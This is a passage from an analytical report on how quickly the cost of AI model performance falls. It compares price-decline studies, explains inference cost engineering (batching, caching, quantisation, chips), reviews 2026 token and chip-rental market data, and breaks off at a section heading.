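Gundlach and colleagues summarise the middle column as 5 to 10 times a year. The software result is very weak because it rests on 13 data points and its interval goes below 1, which means the cost may have risen. They also removed cases in which an old model became more expensive, which they attributed to cheap hosting companies dropping the model. That is reasonable for measuring technical progress, but customers who still depended on the old model did have to pay more.

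On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. This may mean that high performance gets cheaper faster than low performance. Alternatively, any level may get cheaper fastest just after a model first reaches it, and models reached the highest scores most recently.

### New levels fall fastest

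Later work at Epoch AI supports the second reading. In September 2026 Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost had fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter since 2023. To convert this to a yearly rate, one multiplies what is left after each quarter:

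0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.079

After a year the cost is about 8 percent of what it was, which is a fall of about 13 times.

Prices fall faster than average when a performance level is new, and more slowly as it ages. According to a summary in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of a newly reached level at first falls by 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competitors remove it.

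A buyer whose current model is good enough should therefore plan with the slower rate of 4.7 times a year. At that rate, a level that models first reached in late 2024 would become about 22 times cheaper by the end of 2028, compared with about 170 times at the average rate. Even the lower figure may be too high, since the data show no sign that the slowdown stops after two years.

The rate also varies with the kind of work. Roodman and Bye report that prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for game puzzles and 16 to 19 a year for mathematics problems. Some of these falls were sudden. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath hardly changed for a long time and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

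The study's most quoted price drop is much steeper than its average. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 a model they call o3 (the release date is that of the smaller o3-mini) scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. This example shows how fast the cost of a newly reached level of performance can fall, but it would be a poor basis for a long-term forecast.

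### Classes of product and the whole market

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks prices within price tiers, not at a fixed level of performance. Du sorted 60 prices from 2020 to 2026 into economy models (under 50 cents per million input tokens), mid-tier models (50 cents to $5) and flagships (over $5), and fitted an exponential to each group. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models, every 1.55 years for mid-tier models and every 3.59 years for flagships, which means they fell by factors of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 a year.

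The curves fit poorly, accounting for 19 percent of the variation in economy prices, 31 percent in mid-tier prices and 3 percent in flagship prices. Sorting by price also limits what Du could find. A flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the group, so the group's average cannot fall far however quickly its members get cheaper. Du also applies the boundaries inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 price as the first step in the mid-tier decline. Still, the flagship result fits current prices. Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and GPT-6 Astra at $10 would both be flagships by Du's definition, even though they are far more capable than the flagships of 2024.

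*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index like those statistical agencies use to measure inflation. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score that Zhu estimated for each model from many tests. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a typical model already on sale fell by only about 7 percent a year. After adjusting for capability, Zhu found that prices per token fell by about 40 percent a year, or a factor of 1.7, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

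The difference between 7 and 40 percent arises because sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found just one case of a proprietary model's token price changing. A customer who stays with the same model therefore gets almost none of the decline. To get the rest, the customer has to keep switching to new models, and each switch changes model behaviour that the customer may have spent months testing.

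### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it prices | Which models | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens | Cheapest at a fixed score, no reasoning models | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole test runs | Cheapest for their score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole test runs | All | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.6 to 7 times |
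| Roodman and Emberson | Test questions | Cheapest at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Du | Input tokens | Grouped by price | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2 to 1.9 times |
| Zhu | Tokens | All, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

Part of the gap comes from whether prices are measured per token or per test run. When Epoch AI recalculated six of its series using the cost of running the test, the largest change was from a 400-fold annual price decline per token to a 200-fold decline per run. Its data included no reasoning models, which use far more tokens, so the choice of measure could make a larger difference in later estimates.

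Gundlach and colleagues also point to the period their data cover, which begins in April 2024 and so misses what may have been an unusually fast start. This is doubtful because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. The number of models probably matters more. Gundlach and colleagues had 53 data points for the cheapest models on GPQA Diamond alone, while some of Epoch AI's series had only four or five, and a short series can easily produce an extreme rate.

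The largest gap is between studies of the cheapest models and studies of all models. At any given time, buyers pay very different amounts for similar results. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents, ran each task three times and calculated the cost per task solved in all three runs. GLM 5 Turbo solved 57 percent of tasks this consistently, at 58 cents each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 56 percent, at $2.74 each. A study that follows the cheapest model records only the 58 cents, although many customers choose the more expensive model for its speed, supplier or strength at other work.

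The best-supported forecast at present is that the lowest price for a fixed score will fall by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. The lower end of that range suits performance levels first reached a year or two ago. The range does not apply to the average price customers pay.

### Testing bills did not fall

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running each test, regardless of score, had stayed flat or risen. Newer models are larger and reason at greater length, which offset the savings. For models that set a new record, the cost of a run rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The exact rates are uncertain because each test had only five to seven such models, but the cost rose on all three tests.

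The two trends are compatible because, as Altman observed, each step up in performance multiplies the resources needed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

Some of the progress on tests came from spending more. Among the cheapest models on GPQA Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was smaller on the mathematics and software tests. For anyone who budgets for the best available model, the cost of a difficult job will probably rise, at least at first, even if each earlier level of performance keeps getting cheaper.

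### Are the cheap models really as good?

A cheap model may match an expensive one on a test but be worse at other tasks. Its developer may have trained it on the test questions by accident, or chosen the training data with the test in mind. Epoch AI thought the second practice had become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest price falls it found began. Small models are especially suspect because developers often train them to imitate larger models' answers. Epoch AI observed that models trained this way tend to do disproportionately well on tests and to be more brittle in use. The method also favours models with inflated scores, because it picks the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

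Zhu has the best evidence on how much this could matter. Of the nine tests he could check, six showed patterns consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but, under one way of handling measurement error, roughly halved the estimated fall in prices in logarithmic terms. Under Zhu's main method, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. Nobody has run the same check on the thirteenfold estimate. If inflated scores accounted for half of that fall, again in logarithmic terms, the true rate would be about 3.6-fold a year.

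### Are sellers charging less than it costs them?

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that investors let AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices is a subsidy. He expected the price curve to be much flatter if the losses were added back to the prices.

A subsidy would have to keep growing to keep prices falling. At 13-fold a year, the price drops about 2,200-fold in three years. If sellers charged their full costs at the beginning and only a tenth of them at the end, costs would still have fallen 220-fold, or 6-fold a year. If the subsidy then ended, prices would rise tenfold once, undoing about eleven months of decline at the average rate, or eighteen months at the slower rate for older performance levels.

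Gundlach and colleagues argue that competition keeps the prices of open-weight models close to the cost of computing, so these prices offer a partial check on whether subsidies explain the decline. On GPQA Diamond, the cheapest open-weight models became 4.6 times cheaper a year, compared with 5.3 times for the cheapest models overall, so subsidies by the leading labs can explain little of that decline. On the mathematics test the rates were 4.7 and 11.7, so changes in pricing policy could explain more of the decline there. The check is not conclusive, because investors may also be subsidizing the companies that host open-weight models. List prices could also understate the fall, since they leave out discounts that large customers negotiate.

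### Does the fall carry over to real work?

Another reader of the same summary, who signs as Mira, argued that finished work costs more than the answers in a test because it also includes retries, the software around the model, and a person who approves the result. Mira expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than by a factor of 13 a year.

The cost of running a model on routine office work has fallen about as fast as the studies of exams suggest. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks. Qwen3.5 did better than GPT-4, the best model in 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost. That is a tenfold drop per year over two years, though it compares only two models.

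CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives a similar example from a real project. Benjamin Dichter used a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and judge whether each had reused data from a public archive. This cost a little over $100 in August 2026. In March it would have cost several thousand dollars with a model of the same level. Dichter judged the level by a composite score on nine tests, so the problem of tuned models still partly applies.

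The longest and hardest tasks have no comparable price history, and they are currently expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), agents made an average of 262 calls to the model per task, at a cost of about $48. For every model, between 83 and 99 percent of spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, but its total cost was $838 per task solved. In such work, extra calls and longer running times can offset a low token price. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token of the models it compared, but needed the most calls and took an average of 144 minutes per task, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

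None of these price series includes the cost of human checking. Suppose a report costs 50 cents to generate and $5 of an employee's time to check. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from $5.50 to $5.05, a saving of 8 percent. A larger saving would require a model reliable enough that the employee could safely check fewer reports.

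## Engineering and economic models: why costs fall and what could slow them

The price of a fixed level of performance falls when sellers use less chip time per answer, pay less for that time or accept a smaller margin. A forecast depends on which of these is happening, because sellers can give up their margin only once, while engineers may keep improving chips and software for years.

### What a token costs

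A company that runs models usually rents its chips by the hour or could rent them out, so its cost per token depends on how many tokens it gets from each hour:

cost per token = chip rent per hour ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × share of time in use)

price per token = cost per token ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second, it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at about $0.42 per million. If customers keep it busy only 40 percent of the time, the cost rises to about $1.04, and a seller with a gross margin of 50 percent would charge $2.08. The cost of idle time helps explain why OpenAI charges half price to customers who can wait.

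A developer can also cut the cost per task by training a model to reason more briefly, even if the cost per token stays the same.

### Sharing a chip among users

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do about two calculations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that a chip does both jobs at once, so the slower one sets the pace. In the simplest case, with one chip and short texts, the chip time per token is the larger of these two quantities:

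fetching = (bytes per parameter × parameters) ÷ (memory bandwidth × users)

calculating = (2 × parameters) ÷ calculations per second

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second. The number of users appears only in the first line because one fetch serves all the requests the chip is processing together, but each user's token needs its own calculations.

Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters of two bytes each and runs on a chip that costs $3 an hour, reads 3 trillion bytes a second and does 900 trillion calculations a second. The chip must read all the parameters to produce each token, which takes 20 milliseconds, so a single user gets 50 tokens a second at $16.67 per million tokens. The calculations take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so most of the chip is idle the rest of the time. One read can serve many users at once. With 40 users, the chip produces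 2,000 tokens a second at 42 cents per million, and with 300 users the cost falls below 6 cents. At that point the calculations take as long as the read, and adding more users slows everyone down without lowering the cost.

Sellers do not get costs this low, because the chip also has to fetch each user's context separately. Large models also run on many chips, which spend time exchanging results. Adding chips speeds up text generation until the extra time spent on these exchanges exceeds the time saved. Erdil calculates that running a large model as fast as possible costs about three times as much per token as running it as cheaply as possible.

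With chips at $2 an hour, Erdil's model roughly matched the prices of two open-weight Llama models in 2024, and sellers appeared to charge less than twice their chip rent. A newer estimate fits market prices much less well. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calibrated a similar model against 111 real test runs and estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, could generate about 400,000 tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Even at $10 per chip per hour, that is 50 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the input. At list prices of 95 cents per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, a customer would pay $11.60 for the same work, before any discount for stored input. Epoch AI guessed that Kimi K2.6 sells for close to its cost. Either that guess is wrong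 or real chips are far less productive, or less busy, than the estimate assumes. Such models are therefore better for estimating how much a technique helps than what a token costs.

### Reusing stored context

While a model reads, the server stores intermediate results for every token. If the next request begins with the same text, the server can reuse those results and skip most of the calculation, which frees the chip to produce more tokens per hour. Agents gain the most because each step resends the whole history. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) report in *AI Value Capture*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that their coding agents used about 300 input tokens for each output token, and that over 90 percent of the input came from storage. They estimate that they paid an average of 99 cents per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, against list prices of $5 for input and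 $25 for output.

In *AgentX*, their colleagues Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed 393 anonymised coding sessions to test how well different chips do this. With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips could hold about 43 million tokens of context in its fastest memory, and 91 percent of the input was already there. A server with the older B200 chips could hold 22 million, and 73 percent of the input was already there, although the server was handling only half as many sessions. Most of the rest came from slower memory.

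The server also has to send each conversation back to the chip that holds its history. In one set-up with another model, MiniMax M3, this failed so often that only 29 percent of the input came from storage, when 96 percent was possible. Sellers with this problem can still save a lot by fixing it, but those already near 96 percent can save little more.

### Smaller numbers and smaller models

Reducing the precision of each parameter from 8 bits to 4 halves the data to fetch, and recent chips also calculate faster with 4-bit numbers. According to Nishball and colleagues, a system with Nvidia's GB300 chips produces about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100 when both use 8 bits, and 32 times as many when the GB300 uses 4.

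A mixture-of-experts model reduces the calculations per token by dividing much of the network into parts called experts and sending each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, or 3 percent, for each token. The seller must still keep all the parameters in memory, and the chips must fetch most of them for a large batch because different users' tokens need different experts. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest open-weight models at middling and high scores, while ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that an expert stops being useful below a certain size. The mixture-of-experts models they compared were also often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their cost advantage.

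Speculative decoding reduces how often a chip must fetch the large model's weights from memory. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of generating text but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it does not make processing the prompt any faster. The method uses computing power that would otherwise be idle, so it helps little once a chip is fully used.

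Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers or reasoning. The small model has fewer parameters, so running it requires fetching less data and doing less calculation.

Engineers can combine many of these methods. Nishball and colleagues report about 1,000 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek R1 on B300 chips without any of three software improvements. Spreading the model's experts over many chips, and using separate groups of chips to read prompts and write responses, raised this to about 8,000. Predicting several tokens at once, a form of speculative decoding, raised it to 14,000. This last step multiplied the speed by 1.75, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. A seller who already uses all three improvements cannot repeat this fourteenfold gain.

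### Better chips

A new chip usually costs more per hour but produces so many more tokens that each token costs less. Nishball and colleagues estimated that the total cost of owning a GB300 is about 70 percent higher than that of an H100. Combined with their throughput figures, this makes a token about 10 times cheaper on the GB300 at 8 bits and 19 times cheaper with the switch to 4 bits. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 did 12 times as much agent work per dollar as the H100 with one open-weight model. Part of these gains may come from software, because engineers have put less effort into tuning some new models for the H100.

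The next generation, Rubin, more than doubles performance per watt, while Nishball and colleagues expected the capital cost per watt to rise only from $37.40 to $38.10. At those prices, the hardware cost of a token would roughly halve. But they also think Nvidia could charge considerably more without losing customers and so keep much of the saving.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause contributes to falling prices. They began with the cheapest open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost. These prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. They then divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a yearly fall of a little over threefold attributed to algorithms. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight models gives the part due to competition.

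| Cause | GPQA Diamond, fall per year | AIME, fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

"Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and competition, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The 90 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. The estimate also applies only to the models that were cheapest for their score. Among all open-weight models, costs on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year before adjustment for hardware, and may not have fallen.

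The hardware factor is uncertain too. The team took it from an analysis whose title gives a 30 percent annual improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 would leave 3.5 for algorithms, but the team assumed that costs fall by 30 percent, which gives a factor of 1.43 and leaves 3.2. More importantly, raw calculating speed understates how much new chips help with inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this approach and finds that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while raw computing rose 2.6-fold. If inference capacity had outgrown raw computing by the same ratio during 2024 and 2025, and exam questions benefited as much as agents do, the part left for algorithms would drop from 3.2 to about 1.8.

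In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removed the effect of hardware differently, by comparing old and new open-weight models at their mid-2025 prices, when hosts could run all of them on current chips. They estimated an annual fall by a factor of 3 to 4 with one statistical method and about 12 with another, so threefold is near the low end of their estimates.

Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, which gives a seller with a gross margin of 70 percent room for a single 3.3-fold cut. Competition also works mainly through new models, as Zhu's index suggested. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the fall in quality-adjusted prices at 71 percent a year, or 3.4-fold, but only 14 percent for models already on sale. Weighted by use, the prices of those models rose by 11 percent, because two popular ones ended their introductory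 offers. Owners of older models mostly lost customers to newer models instead of matching their prices.

### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the threefold figure with three estimates from training, which cover roughly a decade from 2012. These estimates count calculations directly, so changes in pricing cannot distort them, but they do not measure the cost of running a model.

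| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models, at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 (90 percent) |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.4 (95 percent) |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8.0 (95 percent) |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | none reported |

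The last estimate comes from an experiment that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get bigger. The remaining changes contributed a factor of only 2.6. If this is right, algorithmic progress depends heavily on training budgets continuing to grow. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first estimate and a sixth to each of the others, which produces an average of 2.5 times a year with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

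Progress also depends on the number of people working on it. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that each doubling of research effort has slightly more than doubled efficiency. To sustain that staff growth, a lab with 1,000 researchers would need about 400,000 by the end of 2033. If staff growth slowed to 20 percent a year, efficiency would improve only about 1.2-fold a year under the same relationship.

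AI systems could make up the difference by doing the research themselves. Progress became self-accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are too uncertain. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. The threefold rate could therefore slow sharply or speed up before 2033.

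### What could slow the fall

Memory is the most immediate constraint. Nishball and colleagues reported in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year and that memory factories were running at over 90 percent of capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025. A shortage raises the rent in the cost formula, and one-year contracts for the H100 were up 40 percent from their October 2025 low. If algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year, this would offset a 40 percent increase in less than four months, so only repeated increases would change the trend.

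Chips' memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than their calculating speed. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, puts the gain from Nvidia's A100 to Rubin at 11-fold for bandwidth and at least 56-fold for low-precision calculation. Sellers must therefore serve more users at once to make full use of a new chip, and those users' contexts fill its memory. In Epoch AI's model, a rack reached its maximum output at about 870 users when inputs were 8,000 tokens long, but at about 130 when they were 25,000 tokens long. Across the world's installed chips, however, Epoch AI estimates that total bandwidth is growing faster than calculating power, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold.

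Demand may be growing faster than either. Google and the industry as a whole have been processing about ten times as many tokens each year, which led Epoch AI to expect a shortage of tokens from large models and higher prices for them. Token counts do not show whether people are using large or small models, so the shortage is less certain than this growth implies. Epoch AI also expects everyday users to move to smaller models that are nearly as good, so the price of a fixed level of capability could keep falling even if large models became more expensive to run.

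Electricity is a small part of the cost of a token. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that computing capacity equal to 15 million H100s needs over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 7 cents of electricity an hour for a chip that rents for perhaps $3 an hour, so doubling the price of electricity would barely raise the cost of a token. A shortage of grid connections and power plants would matter more, because it would limit how many chips companies can run and push up the rent of those already connected.

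Numerical precision has little room left to fall. Going from 4 bits to 1 would cut the data to fetch by at most a factor of four, even if the model still worked. Algorithmic progress of 3.2-fold a year would match that in about fourteen months.

Distillation requires a stronger model to copy. If companies stopped training better frontier models, they could still distill the ones they had, so the capabilities already reached would keep getting cheaper for a time. But there would be no better models to copy, and small models would eventually reach the limit of their capacity. Epoch AI thinks models below some size probably cannot have strong general abilities as agents, however developers train them. Developers can also make inference cheaper by training a small model for longer. According to an estimate that Tadepalli cites, making inference about 10 times cheaper this way takes 10 to 100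 times as much computing power in training, which saves money only if the model has enough users.

McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* reviews 13 technologies that could make inference cheaper, including new memory and optical links between chips, and concludes that large savings will require progress across the whole supply chain. It projects that entirely new kinds of computing will not be an option until 2030 or later, so for most of the period to 2033, progress will depend on familiar kinds of improvement.

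### A $10 task after three years

If a model can do a task for $10 today, the task's future cost is $10 divided by the factor by which costs fall each year, once for each year that passes.

| Fall per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $3.33 | $1.11 | $0.37 |
| 4.7 times | $2.13 | $0.45 | $0.10 |
| 13 times | $0.77 | $0.06 | half a cent |

The threefold rate suits a cautious budget. It would hold if algorithms kept improving at about the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, while scarce memory and higher chip prices cancelled the gains from hardware and sellers kept their margins. The rate of 4.7 is Roodman and Bye's figure for a level of performance that models first reached two years ago. It is also very close to the rate for open-weight models before the hardware adjustment, so prices could fall that fast without sellers cutting their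 margins. It is the best central estimate for work that models have been doing adequately for some time.

The thirteenfold annual rate is Emberson and Roodman's average for performance levels of all ages, and over three years it suits a task that only the newest models can do. The price of performance at that level first falls 75-fold a year. If that rate slows evenly to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the price falls about 1,600-fold in three years, which also brings the $10 task close to half a cent. This is the least certain of the three forecasts. Hardware and algorithms improving at the rates in Gundlach's open-weight data would explain a fall of about 97-fold in three years, and removing a 70 percent gross margin would raise that to about 320-fold. The rest would have to come from unusually fast distillation or shorter reasoning, or from cheap models that do better on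 tests than at real work.

All three rates apply to something a model can already do. Once one company has shown that a level is possible, others can copy its methods, distill its model and undercut its price. At the frontier nobody has a cheaper route yet, and the cost of record-setting test runs has been rising. A forecast for a task that no model can do yet therefore needs a date of first success and a starting price as well as a rate:

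cost in a later year = starting price ÷ (yearly rate)^(years since first success)

Epoch AI imagines an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, at an initial cost of $50,000. If this AI arrives at the end of 2028, the same job would cost about $1,850 at the end of 2031 if the cost falls threefold a year, and $23 if it falls thirteenfold a year. If the AI arrives a year later, the cost at the end of 2031 would be 3 times as high at the slower rate and 13 times as high at the faster one.

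## Market data: what buyers pay and what sellers spend

Engineering estimates show how cheaply a company could run a model, while market data show what customers pay and what sellers spend. In 2026, tokens became cheaper, but the chips used to produce them became more expensive to rent.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer chips

*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) tracks two indexes of the average price buyers pay for tokens, because no single price covers the whole market. The first, from the data company Silicon Data, gives more weight to models that sell more tokens. It peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen 54 percent by October, to just under $1. The second, from Ramp, which manages spending for businesses, covers only what those businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It peaked at $1.22 in late February and had since fallen 48 percent, to about 63 cents.

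An average like this can fall even if no seller cuts a price. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million tokens of fresh input and 20 cents per million of stored input. If half of a customer's input comes from storage, the average is $2.10. If the customer switches to agents and the stored share rises to 90 percent, the average drops to 58 cents. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, told Phillips that this shift was part of the reason for the decline. Steve Hou of Silicon Data pointed to price cuts and to customers moving from frontier models to open-weight ones. That move cannot explain the fall in Ramp's index, which leaves out most open-weight models. Neither index measures how much cheaper a given piece of work has become.

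SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly rent for an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Capacity available at short notice had sold out, and customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, although newer chips do the same work for less. The rent figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which SemiAnalysis checks against actual deals. They are better evidence than advertised rents because companies negotiate most rentals privately. But SemiAnalysis also sells this data and arranges some of the deals, so it benefits from interest in the market.

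In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reported that chip rents were still higher at the end of November than a year earlier, and concluded that providing AI costs more than companies can charge for it and that the gap is growing. Only the sellers' accounts can show whether their margins shrank, because rent is a price per hour and customers pay per token. If rent rises 38 percent and the average token price falls 54 percent, a seller needs three times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. A GB300 produces about 17 times as many as an H100, and many of the extra tokens are stored input, which takes very little chip time.

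### What happened to list prices

Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, collected the two companies' price announcements from June to September. The main announcements are below, with prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Input | Stored input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 26 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | July 30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
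| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |

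Prices fell much more for small models than for the most capable ones. In June, OpenAI charged five times as much for Sol's input as for Luna's. By late September, Astra's input cost 100 times as much as the new Luna's. Anthropic lowered its top input and output prices by a fifth in November, when it released Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that customers can more than double the model's speed by paying twice as much. He also thought it was not appreciably better for most purposes than Opus 5.5, which costs half as much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, agree that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks.

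Buyers who can wait may soon pay much less for similar performance. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after Astra at a fifth of the price, and Woolf found it about as good in his own use. That is one programmer's judgement, but it fits the finding that newly reached levels of performance get cheaper fastest.

The price of stored input matters more to agents than its low level suggests, though Woolf probably overstates how much. He estimates that Fable 5.1's 75 percent cut to this price made coding agents 70 to 75 percent cheaper, assuming that stored input accounts for nearly all of their spending. Stored input would have made up about 44 percent of a Fable 5 bill if agents used the mix of tokens that Nishball and colleagues reported for their coding agents and 90 percent of the input was stored. The cut would then have reduced the bill by about a third.

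### Why the bill can still rise

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This measure usually compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, so their bills had grown about ninefold. Nishball and colleagues reported using almost 5 billion tokens per employee per month. Even at their average price of 99 cents per million tokens, that is nearly $5,000 per employee per month, or about 30 percent of what their firm pays its staff.

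Long-running agents are one cause, since each step resends the history of all the earlier ones. Suppose an agent on Opus 5.5 adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each step, and the server stores everything it has already read. The input costs about 32 cents for a 40-step job and about $17.56 for a 400-step job, which is more than 50 times as much for ten times as many steps. Developers can slow this growth by having the agent replace its history with a summary, but the summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later. Reasoning models also raise costs because they write more output tokens for each answer.

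Retries become expensive when tasks are long. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combines inference costs with the idea that an agent's reliability has a half-life: if it completes half of all two-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour ones. The average cost of a success is then:

cost per success = cost per hour × hours × 2^(hours ÷ half-life)

Task lengths here are measured by the time a person would need. An agent with a two-hour half-life that costs $3 per hour of task length would complete a two-hour task for $12, including failed attempts, while a person earning $100 an hour would cost $200. On a 16-hour task the agent would succeed once in 256 attempts, so each success would cost about $12,300, compared with $1,600 for the person. The agent would be cheaper only for tasks of up to about 10 hours. Cutting its price tenfold would raise that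 limit to about 17 hours, while doubling its half-life would raise it to about 20.

In this model, a modest gain in reliability is worth more than a very large price cut. The exact figures hold only if the risk of fatal error is constant throughout the task and retries are independent. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better on long tasks.

Some buyers have begun to hold their spending down. In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In August and September, Ramp's customers used more tokens without spending more, which Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips had not happened before. Kharazian later said that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. But at Vercel, which also gives developers access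 to many models, total spending kept rising even though the cost per token had fallen to 43 percent of its April level, according to data that Woolf reproduces.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of the hardest tasks

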